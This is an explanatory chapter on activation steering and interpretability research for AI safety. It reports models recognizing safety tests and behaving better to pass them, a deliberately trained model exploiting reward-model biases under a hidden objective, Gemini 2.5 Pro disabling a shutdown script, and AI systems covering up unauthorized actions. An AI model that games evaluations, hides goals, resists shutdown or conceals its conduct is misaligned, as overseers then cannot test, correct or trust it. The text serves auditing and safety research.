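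### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector w is usually the average activation at one layer for one set of texts, minus the average at that layer for another set that differs in one respect. For example, one set might contain formal requests and the other casual versions of the same requests.

While the model writes its answer, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to each activation h:

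h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖.

Because w is divided by its length ‖w‖, α alone sets the steering strength. If the two averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), then w is (3, 4), which has length 5. With α = 10, steering turns the activation (2, 0) into (8, 8).

The vector includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the formal requests were also longer, steering might change the length of the answers as well as their tone.

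Researchers mostly choose the layer and the steering strength, α, by trial and error. If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

### How steering compares with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of detecting a concept in text or making a model write about it. The comparison used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

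In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while also bringing in the concept. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent essay about the bridge scores 0 if the model wrote it instead of the recipe the user asked for. For each concept and steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

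| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example responses. Among the methods that add a direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning.

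The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Comparing the two columns also shows that detection scores are a poor guide to steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering. A probe can use some parts of an activation only to cancel noise, and adding the probe's direction changes those parts too. Using labeled examples to choose sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

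This comparison put the SAEs at a disadvantage because the concepts came from automated descriptions of their latents, which are often shallow or wrong. If a latent labeled "bridges" promotes words about engineering, steering with it will produce text about engineering instead of bridges, whereas the other methods learned from examples that matched the label. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the result.

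Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labeling latents differently. They took posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others. They also required some evidence that a latent affects the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

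This shows that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench results suggested, but not that SAEs match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their new concepts, which seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They also kept only the most promising latents, while Wu and colleagues sampled AxBench's concepts without checking whether the latents could steer. Another reason Jørgensen and Hansen give for the difference is that they set the steering strength separately for each latent, which they say was not done in AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept.

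On the concept rating alone, the new latents nearly matched prompting, so the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

### Why the effect varies between prompts

AxBench reports averages over many instructions, which can hide prompts where steering fails. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each prompt separately and found that it varied widely. For some behaviors, the steering vector pushed the answer the wrong way on close to half of the prompts.

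The gradient approximation used in attribution patching helps explain this. If g is the gradient of the logit difference between two answers on a particular prompt, steering changes that difference by about

α (g·w) / ‖w‖.

The vector w stays the same, but the gradient g depends on the prompt. With the vector (3, 4) and α = 10, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a change of +6, while a gradient of (1, −1) gives −2. The same change can also have different results on two prompts. A change of +2 switches the model's answer if the other answer was ahead by 1, but not if it was ahead by 4.

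Researchers may be able to predict which directions will work for steering. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. This fits the AxBench results, where how well a direction detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered the model.

Steering more strongly doesn't reliably solve the problem. In AxBench, raising the strength made every steering method worse at following instructions. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layers, while at the later layers it mostly kept rising. The difference of means still steered better overall at the earlier layers. In the smaller model, it scored 0.297 at the earlier layer and 0.178 at the later one, and in the larger model it scored 0.322 and 0.158.

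Prompting is a better choice than steering for simply getting a model to write about baseball. Steering is more useful when a prompt can't produce the desired behavior. For example, if a developer is trying to keep a model from detecting a test, telling it that the situation is real might well make detection more likely.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test models for misaligned behavior by putting them in invented situations where they could, for instance, deceive someone. The results mean little if the model recognizes the situation as a test and behaves better because of it.

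*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used steering to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

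If the subtraction removed only the suspicion, the 8% shows how the model would have acted on these tests had it believed they were real. But the subtraction may also have removed something else. Suppose the direction is (1, 0.5), where the first number measures suspicion of a test and the second measures caution about causing harm. Subtracting four times this direction lowers suspicion by 4 and caution by 2. The model could then behave worse because it is less cautious, even if its suspicion had never affected its behavior.

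Nanda and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the direction contains concepts related to misalignment and that changing them produced behavior Sonnet would otherwise never show. They doubt this happened here but say researchers need to check for it.

The intervention could also have damaged the model's general abilities. Steering made models in AxBench worse at following instructions, and a model that follows instructions badly may break rules by accident. Subtracting random directions of the same length would help measure this effect. Repeating the experiment with a direction derived from a different set of contrasting prompts would show how much the result depends on the original set.

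The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, especially since Nanda and colleagues consider current alignment tests highly contrived. It is better evidence that the 0% was unreliable. The 0% was already doubtful because the model recognized the tests, and steering let the auditors reduce the influence of that recognition. SAEs did no better than the simple direction in this case.

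More realistic tests would be an alternative, but making them takes a lot of work because the model can recognize text written by a language model. Auditors can also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, to look for signs that the model suspects a test without changing its behavior. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the descriptions mentioned a test although the model had written nothing about one.

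No one can directly verify whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measurements varied as expected. The NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations with users, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare sets of tests. They give less support for using it to judge a single transcript, because NLAs often invent details.

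### Auditing games

Researchers who audit a real model can't check their findings against a known answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model with a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training.

The model first trained on invented documents that described dozens of biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases. It then exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of exploiting reward model biases as well as specific habits.

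Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and questions designed to elicit the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

The result shows that access matters, but it does not show how much the SAEs or other internal methods contributed, because the successful teams also had the data. Nanda and colleagues point out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no documents that describe the objective.

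In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents that carried out the whole investigation themselves. Agents with NLAs found the root cause of the model's behavior more often than agents without them. The agents with NLAs could succeed without access to the training data, and the NLA hadn't been trained on that data either, so searching the training text can't explain the result.

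The success rates were still low. The blog Build Fast with AI reports 12–15% with NLAs and under 3% without, even though the agents without NLAs had other interpretability tools. Ten independent attempts at 12% would include at least one success 72% of the time, compared with 26% at 3%. But attempts on the same model probably tend to fail for the same reasons, and a real auditor would also have to pick the right answer out of several wrong ones.

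NLAs have also produced leads in audits where nobody had planted an objective. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, they showed the model reasoning about how its answers would be graded without writing that reasoning down. An NLA lead also started the search that uncovered the translated prompts behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies. An auditor can use NLAs to suggest explanations, then test those explanations with other methods.

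### DeepMind's pragmatic position

Nanda and colleagues use the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for changing the aims of interpretability. Their team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that indicates progress on that problem. It then tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes.

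The team's experience with SAEs was an important reason. They had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as the disappointing ones with SAE probes.

Nanda and colleagues argue that partial understanding of models has already proved useful, though full understanding remains far away. They suspect that a model's behavior depends on a few clear mechanisms and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress mainly on the clear mechanisms. Since they think powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, they would rather improve methods that could be ready in time.

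Nanda had already made part of this case in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Nanda considers interpretability one safeguard among several, and thinks a method that finds deceptive models with moderate reliability would be very valuable, even though no method is likely to prove that a model is safe.

The team's investigation of shutdown resistance illustrates its preference for simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of math problems in a computer terminal. It saw a warning that the machine would shut down before the model finished, and it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looks like an attempt at self-preservation.

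The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which treated the shutdown as an obstacle to solving the assigned problems and sometimes suggested that the shutdown script was the real puzzle. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the model stopped resisting. As Nanda told Wiblin, it complied even when told that it would be deleted and replaced by a better model.

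The change of prompt supports this explanation. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted most when threatened with deletion. The written reasoning only had to suggest the explanation, so it didn't matter much whether it was a complete record of what the model computed. But the finding may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

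### Objections to the pragmatic position

Some critics say the new approach gives up on breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and a rule requiring results on a task within weeks might have stopped them. The DeepMind team recommends a check after about two weeks of open-ended work, but researchers may continue after it. One critic sees the approach as part of a wider trend in AI safety of settling for small improvements and forgetting that a deep theory of intelligence is possible.

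Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts too many people. They admit they find it hard to tell how many researchers are actually pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Other defenders argue that most progress of any kind comes from small improvements.

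Another objection is that researchers will overfit to their proxy tasks. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could differ from the real goal, but critics reply that researchers who do this still wouldn't know when a task had stopped being a good proxy.

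The history of truth probes supports this objection, since probes that did very well on early deception tests failed on later ones. But the later tests exposed the problem without a deeper theory of deception. The best protection may be for different people to keep designing new tests. This fits the pragmatic approach but takes more work than choosing one task and improving on it.

Nanda and colleagues also accept proxy tasks that aren't practical applications, such as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. Researchers tested the Texas step in the Dallas graph this way. By this standard, much traditional circuit research already qualifies.

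### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao responded the same month with an argument for ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain fully how a network works. One reason Gao gives is that such an explanation could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behavior. For example, an honest model and one that is only waiting for an opportunity to deceive may give identical answers on every test. Gao compares a mechanistic explanation to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program and notice wrong assumptions, whereas printing a few values at a time is slower and can mislead.

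Gao's other main reason is that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Subtracting a direction might suppress evaluation awareness in one model and do something different in the next. If developers had an explanation of how the first model recognizes tests, they could at least check whether it still holds in the next one.

The argument is strongest where behavioral tests fail. But no one has yet produced a complete account of even a small language model. The decomposition of a four-layer model by Bushnaq and colleagues lost much of the model's performance. Partial accounts could still be useful in the way Gao describes, but the unexplained part could contain the mechanism an auditor wants to rule out.

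Work on the ambitious goal continues. In August 2026, the Anthropic paper *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described the hope of reading a network like a computer program. Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than many researchers feared, because if most neurons are understandable, AI agents could study them directly and test explanations at scale. That would weaken DeepMind's argument that full understanding is too far away, but whether most neurons are understandable is disputed.

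### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

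Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more problems, which makes the need for methods that read activations more urgent.

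Another reason is that there is more misbehavior to explain. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability.

Anthropic's position now resembles DeepMind's, but the two teams work differently. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind report that Lindsey's team at Anthropic tends to explore an odd behavior freely and uses a measurable task mainly to confirm what it has found. Nanda's team recommends choosing a task early in most projects.

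The change in models also limits how far DeepMind's shutdown case generalizes. Reading the reasoning worked because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down why it disabled the script. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that being able to read a model's reasoning was remarkably convenient but "very fragile". If a later model disabled the script without giving a reason, researchers could still vary the prompt, but they would have to find the likely explanation another way, perhaps from the model's activations.
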